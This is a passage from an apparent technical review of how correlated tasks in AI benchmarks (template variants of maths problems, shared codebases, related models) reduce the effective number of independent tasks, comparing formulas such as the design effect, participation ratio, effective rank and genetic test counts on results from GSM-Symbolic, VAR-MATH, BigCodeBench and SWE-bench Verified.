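Mathematics provides more evidence, because it is easy to change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. This produced 50 test sets, each containing one variant of every template. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. Scores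 varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

The two models' gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller than unrelated questions would typically produce. If a model averages 80%, its scores on sets of 100 unrelated questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets typically differ by about 18. Sets that share templates differ less, because the part of a result that depends on the template is the same in every set. Their standard deviation is 4√(1 − ρ), where ρ is again the intra-family correlation. If both models average around 80%, their gaps correspond to ρ values of roughly 0.55 and 0.3. These estimates are rough because the gap between two extremes is a noisy statistic, but they show that variants of a template did tend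 to succeed and fail together.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that most of their 25 models did worse on the variants than on the original questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models with a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates, so 50 variants of one question did not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants may still have been harder for the other twelve, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can miss a moderate difference.

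The variants were not quite equivalent to the originals either. Długosz and colleagues found that they contained larger numbers, and for four of the eight models, the change was no longer significant after allowing for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote short Python programs instead of doing the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. The models are old and small (all under 30 billion parameters). Still, two variants that differ only in the size of their numbers may be almost the same task for a model with a calculator, even if they are different tasks for a model without one.

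### How strongly results cluster within a template

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) made up to five variants of each problem from three sets of American competition problems. For each model, they report a loose score, which is the average over all variants, and a strict score, which counts a problem only if the model solves every variant of it. Comparing the two scores shows how much a model tends to pass or fail variants of the same problem together.

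On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a loose score of 87.0% and a strict score of 76.7%. If results on the five variants of each problem were independent, the strict score would be about 50% (0.87⁵). Five of the thirty problems could not be turned into templates and apparently had only one version each, but accounting for them raises the expected strict score only to 56%.

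If success rates on different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the two scores imply a ρ of 0.5 to 0.6, depending on how the single-version problems are treated. That is about twice the 0.28 implied by Miller's error bars for school problems in ten languages. With ρ at 0.6, five variants of a problem give as much information about a model's average as one and a half unrelated problems.

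Weaker models are more relevant to claims that a model can't do a task, and their results clustered at least as much. The 7-billion-parameter model Light-R1-7B-DS had a loose score of 30.3% and a strict score of 17.1% on the same problems. If its results on different variants had been independent, its strict score would have been about 5%, nearly all of it from the single-version problems. The same calculation puts ρ between 0.6 and 0.7. Yao and colleagues don't report how often a model failed all five variants of a problem, but under the beta distribution with ρ = 0.6, this model would do so on about half the problems, compared with 16% if its results were independent.

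Some of this clustering may come from how the variants were made. One problem in another of the three sets is to find the angle between two lines. The slopes change from variant to variant, but the answer is always 45 degrees, so a model that remembers the original answer gets every variant right.

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 randomly chosen GSM-Symbolic variants and the original of each. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, it answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants correctly. It got only the original right in 18 pairs and only the variant right in 5, so it got both right in 961 pairs and both wrong in 16. If the results were independent, fewer than one pair would be expected to have both wrong. The correlation between results on originals and variants is 0.59, and the highest possible with these success rates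 is 0.78.

Those 16 pairs are not 16 separate observations, because the 1,000 variants come from 100 templates. Each original appears about ten times, and the model ran at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable, so a few templates could account for all 16. Kutakh describes one template that the model failed on every instance with each of three methods. The problem is to find the cost of filling a 111-foot flower bed with plants at $6 each, when the owner already has 17. The flowers grow 12 inches wide, and the owner "needs to leave 1.5 feet between every plant".

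The reference answer of $342 is correct if each plant takes up 1.5 feet in total, so that 74 plants fit. The model kept answering about $162, which is correct if each plant takes up one foot and the gap takes up another 1.5 feet, so that only 44 fit. The model's reading is at least as natural as the official one. Kutakh proposes giving such problems to people to see whether the model or the question is at fault. In a suite meant to detect a dangerous capability, a flaw like this in one template would add ten failures that are not evidence of inability.

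The solution method also changed which variants passed or failed together. In another template, the model answered nearly all instances of the original correctly with every method, but it failed 2 of 11 variants when it reasoned in words and 9 of 11 when it wrote code. Over all 1,000 pairs, the correlation between original and variant was only 0.37 when the model wrote a single program, even with the same questions and model. The difference between 0.59 and 0.37 is uncertain because there were so few failures, but it is a reason not to apply an estimate of ρ from one way of running a model to another.

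### Searching a template for hard variants

Variants of one template can differ in difficulty, even when random variants suggest otherwise. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched templates for variants that would be hard for a given model. Their program changes one name or number at a time, runs the model, and keeps the variants whose responses least resemble the model's correct responses to the same template. Six rounds reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the retained variants to zero for the typical GSM-Symbolic template.

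Larger models also did worse on some variants. Compared with the original questions, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct fell by 2.2% on random variants and by 9.0% on variants explored by the search. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell by only 2.3% under the search. But when Mondorf and colleagues sorted each template's variants by estimated difficulty, Llama solved only 42% of the hardest 5%.

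The search exaggerates how much variants typically differ, because it selects them based on the model's own responses, which comes close to selecting failures. It does show that a model that solves a template's ordinary variants may still fail others. For a claim that a model is unable to do a task, it would be useful to search for variants the model can solve after it has failed, say, ten random variants of a template, but Mondorf and colleagues did not do this.

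## How is a table of results turned into an effective number of tasks?

The experiments with variants used task families that researchers had built. For most suites nobody has built such families, and the evaluator has only an outcome matrix. If two tasks are related, the same models should tend to pass both. Several fields have formulas that turn such patterns into an effective number. These formulas can give answers as different as 3.5 and 10.1 for the same results, because their inventors wanted to answer different questions.

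### From passes and failures to correlations

The evaluator starts by calculating the correlation between every two tasks across the models. Suppose that twenty models attempt two tasks. Nine pass both, nine fail both, one passes only the first task and one passes only the second. If a is the number of models that pass both, b and c the numbers that pass only one, and d the number that pass neither, then

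correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

In this case the correlation is (81 − 1)/100, or 0.8. It would be 0 if each of the four possible outcomes occurred for five models. The correlations between all pairs of T tasks form a T × T table called the correlation matrix, which has ones on its diagonal.

Tasks that every model passes or every model fails have no defined correlation with other tasks, so the evaluator has to leave them out. This is a serious loss when the evaluator wants to show that models can't do something, because that claim may rest on the tasks that no model has solved. Tasks that only one model has solved stay in the table but add little reliable information. If only one of twenty models solved each of two tasks, the correlation between the tasks is 1 if the same model solved both and −0.05 if different models did.

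Some researchers use covariances instead, which give more weight to tasks on which models differ more. A task that half the models pass then has about five times the weight of a task that 5% pass. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), a study of how many independent signals AI benchmarks provide, subtracts each task's pass rate but doesn't rescale the results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares survey answers from people and from language models, and rescales every question to the same variance because the spread of answers differed between these sources. In a suite of dangerous tasks, rescaling keeps the hardest tasks from having almost no weight, but it also magnifies correlations that depend on one or two successes.

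The rest of this section uses one example, a suite of twelve tasks in three families of four. The correlation is 0.8 between tasks in the same family and 0 between tasks in different families. In real suites, correlations between families are rarely 0, because stronger models do better on nearly everything. Without differences in general ability, the 0.8 corresponds to ρ in the design effect.

### What an eigenvalue measures

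An evaluator can give each model a weighted score by rescaling the results on each task to a variance of 1, multiplying them by a weight for that task and adding them up. Weights can be negative, but their squares must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone would increase the score's variance. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the greatest variance across models that any such score can have. The second largest is the greatest variance of any such score that is uncorrelated with the first score, and so on, until there are as many eigenvalues as tasks.

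In the example, one of the best scores gives a weight of ½ to each task in one family. The family's sixteen correlations, four of 1 and twelve of 0.8, add up to 13.6, and the score's variance is a quarter of that, or 3.4. Each of the three families has such a score. The remaining scores compare tasks within a family. The difference between two tasks in the same family, divided by √2, has a variance of (1 + 1 − 1.6)/2, or 0.2. A family of four allows three uncorrelated comparisons. The matrix therefore has three eigenvalues of 3.4 and nine of 0.2, which add up to 12, the total variance of the twelve tasks.

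The three large eigenvalues reflect how good models are at each family, and the nine small ones reflect quirks of individual tasks. Counting the small ones fully would give twelve directions, and ignoring them would give three.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues. In the example it is 144 / (3 × 3.4² + 9 × 0.2²), or 4.1. Sha and Zhao trace it to physicists in the 1970s who studied disordered solids and wanted to know how many atoms a vibration or an electron spreads over.

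Climate scientists use the participation ratio to count the independently varying patterns in a field such as a map of air pressure. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, add up the squared departures from average over the whole map at each moment. They then match the mean and variance of this sum to a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squares of independent normal variables. For normally distributed data with eigenvalues λ, the sum has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². If there were ν independent patterns, each with variance a, the mean would be νa and the variance 2νa². Dividing the squared mean by half the variance gives the participation ratio for the data and ν for the independent patterns.

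For an outcome matrix, the corresponding sum is the squared distance between one model's results and the average results. The participation ratio describes how varied the models' profiles are, which is a different matter from how precisely the suite measures an average. The difference is easy to see without eigenvalues, because Σλ² equals the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix. With n tasks and r for the entries of the matrix,

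effective number for an average = n² / Σr,

participation ratio = n² / Σr².

The first formula gives 144/40.8, or 3.5, the same as dividing 12 by the design effect of 3.4. When all families have m tasks and are unrelated to each other, the participation ratio is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²), which is n divided by the design effect with ρ² in place of ρ. Squaring brings weak correlations close to zero. When ρ is 0.3, the sixty capture-the-flag challenges from six templates have 16.2 effective tasks for estimating an average, but their participation ratio is 33. Using 33 to calculate the average's error bar would make it too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

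Squaring the correlations also removes their minus signs, so the participation ratio treats negative correlations like positive ones. If two tasks have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because models specialise in one or the other, their errors partly cancel when averaged. Their average is then as precise as the average of four independent tasks, but their participation ratio is only 1.6.

### The effective rank

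The rank of a correlation matrix is the number of its eigenvalues that are not zero. Engineers who process signals sometimes adjust a parameter until a matrix loses rank, for example to locate the sources of a substance that spreads through a material. But rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so a method that improves its answer in small steps can't minimise it. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced a smooth substitute in 2007. If p is each eigenvalue's share of the total,

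effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p).

The effective rank uses the same formula as the Vendi score, but applies it to correlations between results instead of similarities between texts. In the example, the three large eigenvalues each have a share of 0.283 and the nine small ones 0.017 each. Together, the small ones account for 15% of the variance but 36% of the entropy, and the effective rank is 5.4. Roy and Vetterli interpret the effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions.

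Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, that both measures belong to a series that ecologists also use to count species. The general formula is (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)). When q is 0, it counts every nonzero eigenvalue, which gives 12 in the example. It approaches the effective rank as q approaches 1 and equals the participation ratio when q is 2. As q grows without limit, the result depends only on the largest eigenvalue and approaches 12/3.4, or about 3.5. This matches the number for an average only because the families are equal in size. Del Giudice recommends the effective rank for general use and the participation ratio for a more cautious estimate.

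### Counts of independent tests

Geneticists use an effective number for another reason, to limit false positives when they test a very large number of DNA variants for links to a disease. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) explains that if each of k independent tests has a false-positive rate of α, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^k. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5% by setting the threshold for each test at 0.05/k. But people often inherit neighbouring variants together, so many tests nearly repeat each other and the threshold is stricter than necessary. Geneticists therefore replace k with an effective number of tests.

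Cheverud proposed a formula in 2001, which Nyholt adopted in 2004:

1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k).

The formula gives k when all k tests are unrelated (eigenvalue variance 0) and 1 when they are identical (variance k), and the result falls linearly as the variance rises. In the example, the variance is 2.09 and the result is 10.1.

Li and Ji count one test for each eigenvalue of at least 1, then add the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 3.4 counts as 1.4 and one of 0.2 counts as 0.2, so three eigenvalues of 3.4 and nine of 0.2 give 3 × 1.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 6.0. Galwey's formula, (Σ√λ)² / Σλ, gives 7.6 for the same eigenvalues. It is the member of Del Giudice's series with q = ½, so small eigenvalues affect it more than they affect the effective rank.

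| Count for twelve tasks in three families | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 6.9 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Effective rank | 8.8 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Li and Ji | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Galwey | 10.3 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 11.3 | 10.1 | 9 |

Cinar and Viechtbauer note that these genetic formulas agree when tests are all unrelated or all identical, but differ in between. The last column shows how far apart they can be. If the four tasks in each family are exact copies, there are only three different tasks, but Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gives nine. For sixty challenges built from six templates, with ten identical variants of each, it gives 51. Del Giudice advises against this formula because it overestimates the effective number and because nothing justifies its values between the extremes.

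A less obvious defect of Li and Ji's count is that it is always a whole number if no eigenvalue is negative. In the example, it stays at 6 for every ρ from two thirds to just below 1, then drops to 3 when ρ reaches 1. Two evaluators could therefore report very different counts from slightly different estimates of ρ, or the same count from very different estimates.

### Choosing a count

The evaluator needs the effective number of tasks from the design effect, 3.5 in the example, to calculate the error bar of an average score. The other counts are too high for this purpose.

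An evaluator faces multiple testing when checking, for each of the twelve tasks separately, whether models with some training feature pass more often than models without it. If no such difference exists and the test statistics are normally distributed with the example's correlations, dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by Galwey's 7.6 produces at least one false positive about 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The rate is about 6.4% with Li and Ji's 6.0 and about 9% with the participation ratio. Dividing by the full twelve keeps the rate below 5% but is somewhat strict, at 3.4%.

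One example can't settle which genetic formula is best. In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, Li and Ji's count agreed well with simulations. An evaluator with a few dozen tasks doesn't need a count to test whether a difference could be due to chance, and can use a permutation test instead. Cinar and Viechtbauer note that many regard permutation tests as the gold standard, but that they take a lot of computing at the scale of a genome. For a suite, the evaluator can shuffle the training labels among the models thousands of times, keeping each model's results together, and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

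The number of skills is harder to define. The example has three skills by construction, one for each family, but no formula gives 3 when ρ is 0.8. Del Giudice distinguishes *effective dimensionality*, which summarises all the variation, from *intrinsic dimensionality*, the number of variables that describe its important features. Effective dimensionality can be higher than intrinsic dimensionality because of peculiarities of single tasks, or lower because the skills are correlated. For example, a suite that measures five closely related skills might have a participation ratio of two. To estimate the number of skills, an evaluator has to decide which eigenvalues are too large to be due to chance, which depends on how many models were tested on the suite.

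### Too few models

Even unrelated tasks rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a real table, because a few models will pass or fail both by chance. With N models, the squared correlation between two unrelated tasks averages about 1/N. The sum of all squared correlations among T tasks is then about T + T²/N instead of T, and the participation ratio comes out near

TN / (T + N).

With results from ten models, twelve independent tasks therefore give an effective number of only 5.5. The number rises to 9.7 with fifty models and 11.3 with two hundred. Sixty independent tasks attempted by ten models give 8.6, so it would be wrong to report that low number as evidence of redundancy. Sha and Zhao derive the same baseline from a general law about the eigenvalues of random matrices. When they shuffled the results of 22 benchmarks to destroy any relation between tasks, the effective numbers came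 within 10% of the baseline.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, extend the rule to data that do have structure. They study recordings of neurons, where both the neurons and the stimuli are small samples from much larger populations, and find that

1/estimate ≈ 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true value.

If the evaluator only wants to know about the tasks in the suite, the tasks are not a sample and their term drops out. For the twelve tasks, whose true participation ratio is 4.1, ten models would give a ratio of about 1/(0.1 + 0.24), or roughly 3. The rule seems to work for AI benchmarks too. When Sha and Zhao cut the number of models in one coding benchmark's results from 153 to 10, the participation ratio fell from 29 to 7, close to the rule's prediction of just under 8.

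Chun and colleagues also use an estimator that removes the main source of the bias. The square of an estimated correlation includes the square of its error, which is never negative, so errors add up instead of cancelling. Their estimator multiplies only quantities from different rows and different columns, so each error is multiplied by an unrelated one and the products average out. A small bias remains because the result is a ratio of two estimates.

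Another remedy is *shrinkage*. In small samples, large eigenvalues tend to be estimated as too large and small ones as too small, so statisticians pull them towards each other. Del Giudice recommends a method by Ledoit and Wolf that works even when there are more variables than observations, as in most AI suites. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) tests such corrections by measuring how far the estimated eigenvalues are from the true ones. In the simplest version of shrinkage, the evaluator multiplies all correlations between different tasks by the same factor below 1. If the correlations in the example were already accurate, a factor of 0.75 would lower 0.8 to 0.6 and raise the participation ratio from 4.1 to 5.8. Too much shrinkage makes tasks look more independent than they are, which in a safety case is more dangerous than making them look less independent.

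Evaluators can use *parallel analysis* to find out which eigenvalues reflect real structure. They shuffle each task's results among the models, separately for every task, which preserves the task's pass rate but leaves only chance correlations with other tasks. After many shuffles, they keep only the original table's eigenvalues that exceed, say, 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones. With a hundred models, the largest eigenvalue of twelve unrelated tasks is usually below 2, so the method would keep three eigenvalues of around 3.4 and count three skills. With ten models, chance often produces an eigenvalue above 3.4. Del Giudice lists parallel analysis among the best methods for this purpose but warns that it can find too few skills when the skills are strongly correlated.

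### Noisy results and pass/fail scores

Randomness in the models' answers weakens the correlations between tasks, so related tasks look more independent than they are. A shortage of models has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of the inside of language models, reports both biases in the same measure.

Psychologists describe noise by a test's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from what it is meant to measure. The observed correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a single run on each of the twelve tasks has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.56, and the participation ratio rises from 4.1 to 6.2. Evaluators can largely avoid this inflation by running every task at least twice. Chun and colleagues multiply results from one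 trial by results from another, and because the noise is unrelated between trials, it cancels on average.

Scoring tasks as pass or fail also weakens correlations, since it discards how close a model came. A *tetrachoric correlation* is meant to correct for this. It assumes that a normally distributed quantity lies behind each result and that a model passes if this quantity exceeds a threshold set by the task's difficulty. A program calculates the correlation between the hidden quantities from the two pass rates and the share of models that pass both tasks. If half the models pass each task and the hidden correlation is r, the ordinary correlation between passes and failures is (2/π) arcsin r. An ordinary correlation of 0.8 then corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.95, and the participation ratio of the twelve tasks drops from 4.1 to 3.2.

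Sha and Zhao tested the size of this bias on artificial results for 500 tasks and 100 models, generated from between one and twenty skills so that they knew the true number. The participation ratio was between 1.5 and 8 times too high, with the largest errors when there were few skills. Using tetrachoric correlations reduced the ratio by 41% to 51% but often left it too high, and parallel analysis recovered the number of skills more accurately. Still, suites with more skills nearly always had higher participation ratios, so the ratio was much better for ranking suites than for counting skills.

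Tetrachoric correlations also remove the limit that a difference in difficulty puts on ordinary correlations. For the original and obfuscated versions of a challenge, the ordinary correlation could be at most 0.09, but the tetrachoric correlation could be as high as 1. Estimating the tetrachoric correlation reliably would still take very many runs, because so few runs fail the original version.

The method is unreliable when one of the four possible outcomes never occurs, because the estimate then goes to 1 or −1. If two hard tasks were each solved by only one model, a different one for each task, their tetrachoric correlation would be −1, based on only two successes. Programs also estimate each pair separately, so the results may be inconsistent with each other. The matrix then has negative eigenvalues, which is impossible for variances, and Del Giudice's software replaces it with the nearest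 matrix that has none.

These corrections are for questions about skills. An evaluator calculating the error bar of an average should use the uncorrected correlations, because the average is calculated from the same noisy passes and failures.

### Models that resemble each other

All these calculations treat the models as independent draws from a population, but developers often train several models on overlapping data or derive one from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

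Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extended a text-only model to images, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An evaluator who used only published information to identify related models would have counted these two as separate.

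More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This matters for current evaluations, which tend to focus on the strongest models. In agentic coding, Sha and Zhao similarly found that the average correlation between agents' results on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.43 among earlier submissions to 0.55 among later ones, although rising pass rates can cause part of such a change.

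The evidence from multiple-choice questions is indirect, because an outcome matrix records only that two models failed, not which wrong answers they gave. Any solver is also prone to some wrong answers, whatever its training. But pairs of models that agree on 97% or more of their errors will have almost identical columns in the matrix, so the second column adds almost no information.

Related models can make unrelated tasks look related. If one developer's models happen to be good at both cryptography and web security, and five of them are in the table, their five joint successes look like evidence that the two tasks share a skill, though they might all come from one decision about training data. For the chance correlations between unrelated tasks, the effective number of models is approximately the participation ratio of the correlation matrix between models. If fifty models consist of ten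 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between groups, the effective number of models is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.64), or about 14. The estimated effective number of tasks for twelve independent tasks would then be a little over 6, instead of the 9.7 expected from fifty independent models.

The usual shuffle doesn't reveal this problem. It moves each task's results among models at random, which breaks up both the groups of similar models and the families of tasks, so the baseline stays near 9.7. An evaluator who found a value of 6 would mistake the similarity among models for a relationship among tasks.

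Keeping one model from each group removes most of this bias, but it leaves only ten models, and with ten models even independent tasks give an effective number of about 5.5. Weighting each of the five models in a group by one fifth uses all the data and averages out some of their noise, but ten groups still provide little more than ten independent observations. To estimate the uncertainty of the final count, the evaluator should resample whole groups of models instead of single models, as Długosz and colleagues did with whole templates.

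## What have these counts found in AI benchmarks?

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, March 2026) has the largest set of published counts, with participation ratios for 22 benchmarks. Sha and Zhao built the outcome matrices from public results and subtracted each task's pass rate. The study covers more than 8,400 model evaluations, but most come from two leaderboards with only three and six scores per model. The more detailed matrices cover 12 to 199 models each.

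| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Participation ratio | Ratio if tasks were unrelated | Variance in largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-complete | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | 36.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | 49.6 | 37.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 | 84 | 3.7 | 65.6 | 51.5% |
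| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 81.0% |

In BigCodeBench, models write short Python programs that use common software libraries. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on 14 academic subjects. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call software functions correctly. All six benchmarks have far lower ratios than unrelated tasks would have with the same number of models.

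BFCL sorts its tasks into 20 categories. Sha and Zhao correlated the models' scores on these categories and merged those that ranked models similarly, which left seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript formed one group, with correlations of up to 0.84. Six categories that involve several functions formed another, and five with longer conversations formed a third. The number of groups depends on where the merging stops, and it measures something different from the participation ratio of 1.5. A category that ranks models differently from the rest counts as a full group even if it contributes little variance. The participation ratio stays close to 1 because one component has 81% of the variance, whatever else the benchmark contains.

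The ratio also depends on the level of detail. MMLU-Pro's ratio is 6.8 when calculated from single questions but 1.1 when calculated from the averages for its 14 subjects. Models' rankings in mathematics and physics are almost identical (rank correlation 0.99). Among these models, those that score well in one subject also score well in the other, but this doesn't make a physics question a near-duplicate of a mathematics question.

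### Libraries, codebases and families

Sha and Zhao compared samples of 100 BigCodeBench tasks to find out what makes the ratio high. The participation ratio was about 18 for tasks that all used pandas, a Python library for tables of data, and about 19 for tasks spread over seven libraries. Pairs of tasks that shared more libraries were hardly more correlated than other pairs.

Shared libraries, differences in difficulty and the length of solutions together explained 10.6% of the variation in correlation between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, such as the kind of algorithm each requires. But they did not measure that structure, and much of the remaining variation may be noise. With 153 models, chance would give unrelated tasks an average correlation of about 0.06, ignoring signs, and the average in BigCodeBench is only 0.13.

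A shared library or topic is therefore weak evidence that models will pass or fail two tasks together, and grouping BigCodeBench by library would produce families of little use. Treating tasks from one library as independent would still be risky, because the participation ratio squares correlations and so is barely affected by weak ones. Correlations only 0.01 higher within libraries than between them would roughly account for the difference between 18 and 19. With ρ at 0.01, a hundred pandas tasks would have a design effect of about 2, and would estimate a model's average over all libraries no better than fifty unrelated tasks. Both ratios are approximate, so the true excess could be anywhere from about zero to 0.02.

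Tasks from the same codebase have more in common than tasks that only use the same library. In 32% of pairs of agents on SWE-bench Verified, the agent with the lower overall score does better on at least one repository. For example, the second-best agent solved 54.5% of the issues from the astronomy package astropy, and the third-best solved 77.3%. These percentages fit 12 and 17 issues out of 22, a difference of five issues. Chance alone would produce many such reversals, because there are twelve repositories and some are small.

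These findings do not apply to tasks made from one template. Variants of mathematics problems had values of ρ between roughly 0.3 and 0.7, far higher than those for BigCodeBench tasks that share a library.

### How many dimensions are real?

BigCodeBench's ratio of 28.9 is much higher than the eight dimensions that Sha and Zhao could confirm. They shuffled the results a hundred times, as in parallel analysis, and only eight of the original eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile of the corresponding shuffled ones. The first was twelve times its threshold, but the eighth exceeded its threshold by only 3%.

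Sha and Zhao also split the models into random halves fifty times and checked whether both halves produced the same components. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for all later ones. They conclude that two or three dimensions reproduce reliably. The test may be too strict for the later components, which are nearly equal in size and can therefore mix. Two halves may contain the same directions but divide them differently among the components.

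A large first component can push the participation ratio below a benchmark's number of real dimensions. Sha and Zhao describe the ratio as an upper limit on a benchmark's breadth, but BFCL is an exception in their own results. Its ratio is 1.5, and a parallel analysis in their appendix finds three components, although the main text reports only one. This undercount matters for dangerous capabilities, because a skill that few models have would be one of the small components.

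### The count depends on the models

All of these figures depend on which models were tested as well as on the tasks. With results from 47 models, MMLU-Pro has a participation ratio of 6.8. With a different set of 118 models, nearly the same questions have a ratio of 20.8. The number of models explains only a little of the gap, because correcting both figures for it gives about 8 and 25. The rest must come mainly from which models each set contains.

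Even the sign of a correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included. Among 188 well-known models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and on reasoning about long stories (MuSR) have a rank correlation of −0.64. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation is about +0.5. Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to model size, because large models do better than small ones on both benchmarks and the full leaderboard has a different mix of sizes.

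The evidence conflicts on whether scores on different tasks are more closely related among weak models or strong ones. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models that process images as well as text. On the MMBench benchmark, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the fifty weakest models, and clearly lower ones among the fifty strongest. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, Sha and Zhao found the highest participation ratio among the weakest models (2.65 for six benchmarks). It fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking and rose again to 2.52 among the best.

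On SWE-bench Verified, the participation ratio fell by 28% as the average success rate of submitted agents rose from 25% to 66%. (The drop was 17% in a second comparison in the same paper, with different average success rates.) A task that nearly every agent solves contributes almost no variance, and this alone can lower the ratio. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that newer agents had become more alike. To account for this, Sha and Zhao picked out 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20% between early and late agents. On these, the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend.

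This control shows that ceiling effects can account for the decline, but it doesn't rule out other changes. The 70 tasks are unusual because their variance stayed the same while agents improved. That happens only if a task's pass rate hardly moves or rises from below one half to about the same distance above it. The other 430 tasks could still have become more closely related.

### Correlations between whole benchmarks

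The same methods work on the average scores of whole benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard reports six such scores, which have a participation ratio of 1.7. Two of the six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH (a collection of reasoning puzzles), have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the participation ratio by less than 0.02 but moves the top model down to fourth, so a benchmark that is redundant by this measure can still affect which model ranks first.

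Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of more than a dozen. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These values are partly due to the wide range of models compared. One benchmark has results for models released from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

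In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second component, of borderline significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Several of Anthropic's Claude models are at one end and several of OpenAI's models are at the other. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar entries in the data, which may have made the first component look larger than it is.

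Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. Models might have one underlying ability that affects everything they do, or they might have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for an inability claim, because if the second explanation is right, a developer could train a model in one dangerous skill without raising its other scores. Correlations among today's models would then be little help in predicting what that model can do.

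### Does SWE-bench Verified contain eight independent tasks?

A reader might take the participation ratio of 7.9 to mean that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are worth eight independent ones. The arithmetic already speaks against this. The largest component has 34.4% of the variance, and a component of that size limits the ratio to 1/0.344², or about 8.5, however many other directions there are. So the ratio mostly reflects how strongly agents differ in overall ability. When Sha and Zhao also subtracted each agent's average score, which removes most of that difference, the ratio rose to 30.8. (Elsewhere they give the largest component's share as 50.5%, but this is incompatible with a ratio of 7.9, because it would limit the ratio to 3.9.)

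The components also describe agents more than tasks. The first is almost perfectly correlated with an agent's overall success rate. The second separates agents submitted before 2025 from later ones, and correctly orders a random pair of one earlier and one later agent 97% of the time. The third separates agents built on openly released models from those that use proprietary ones. Only the fourth relates to the content of the tasks, separating issues in Django from issues in the documentation tool Sphinx.

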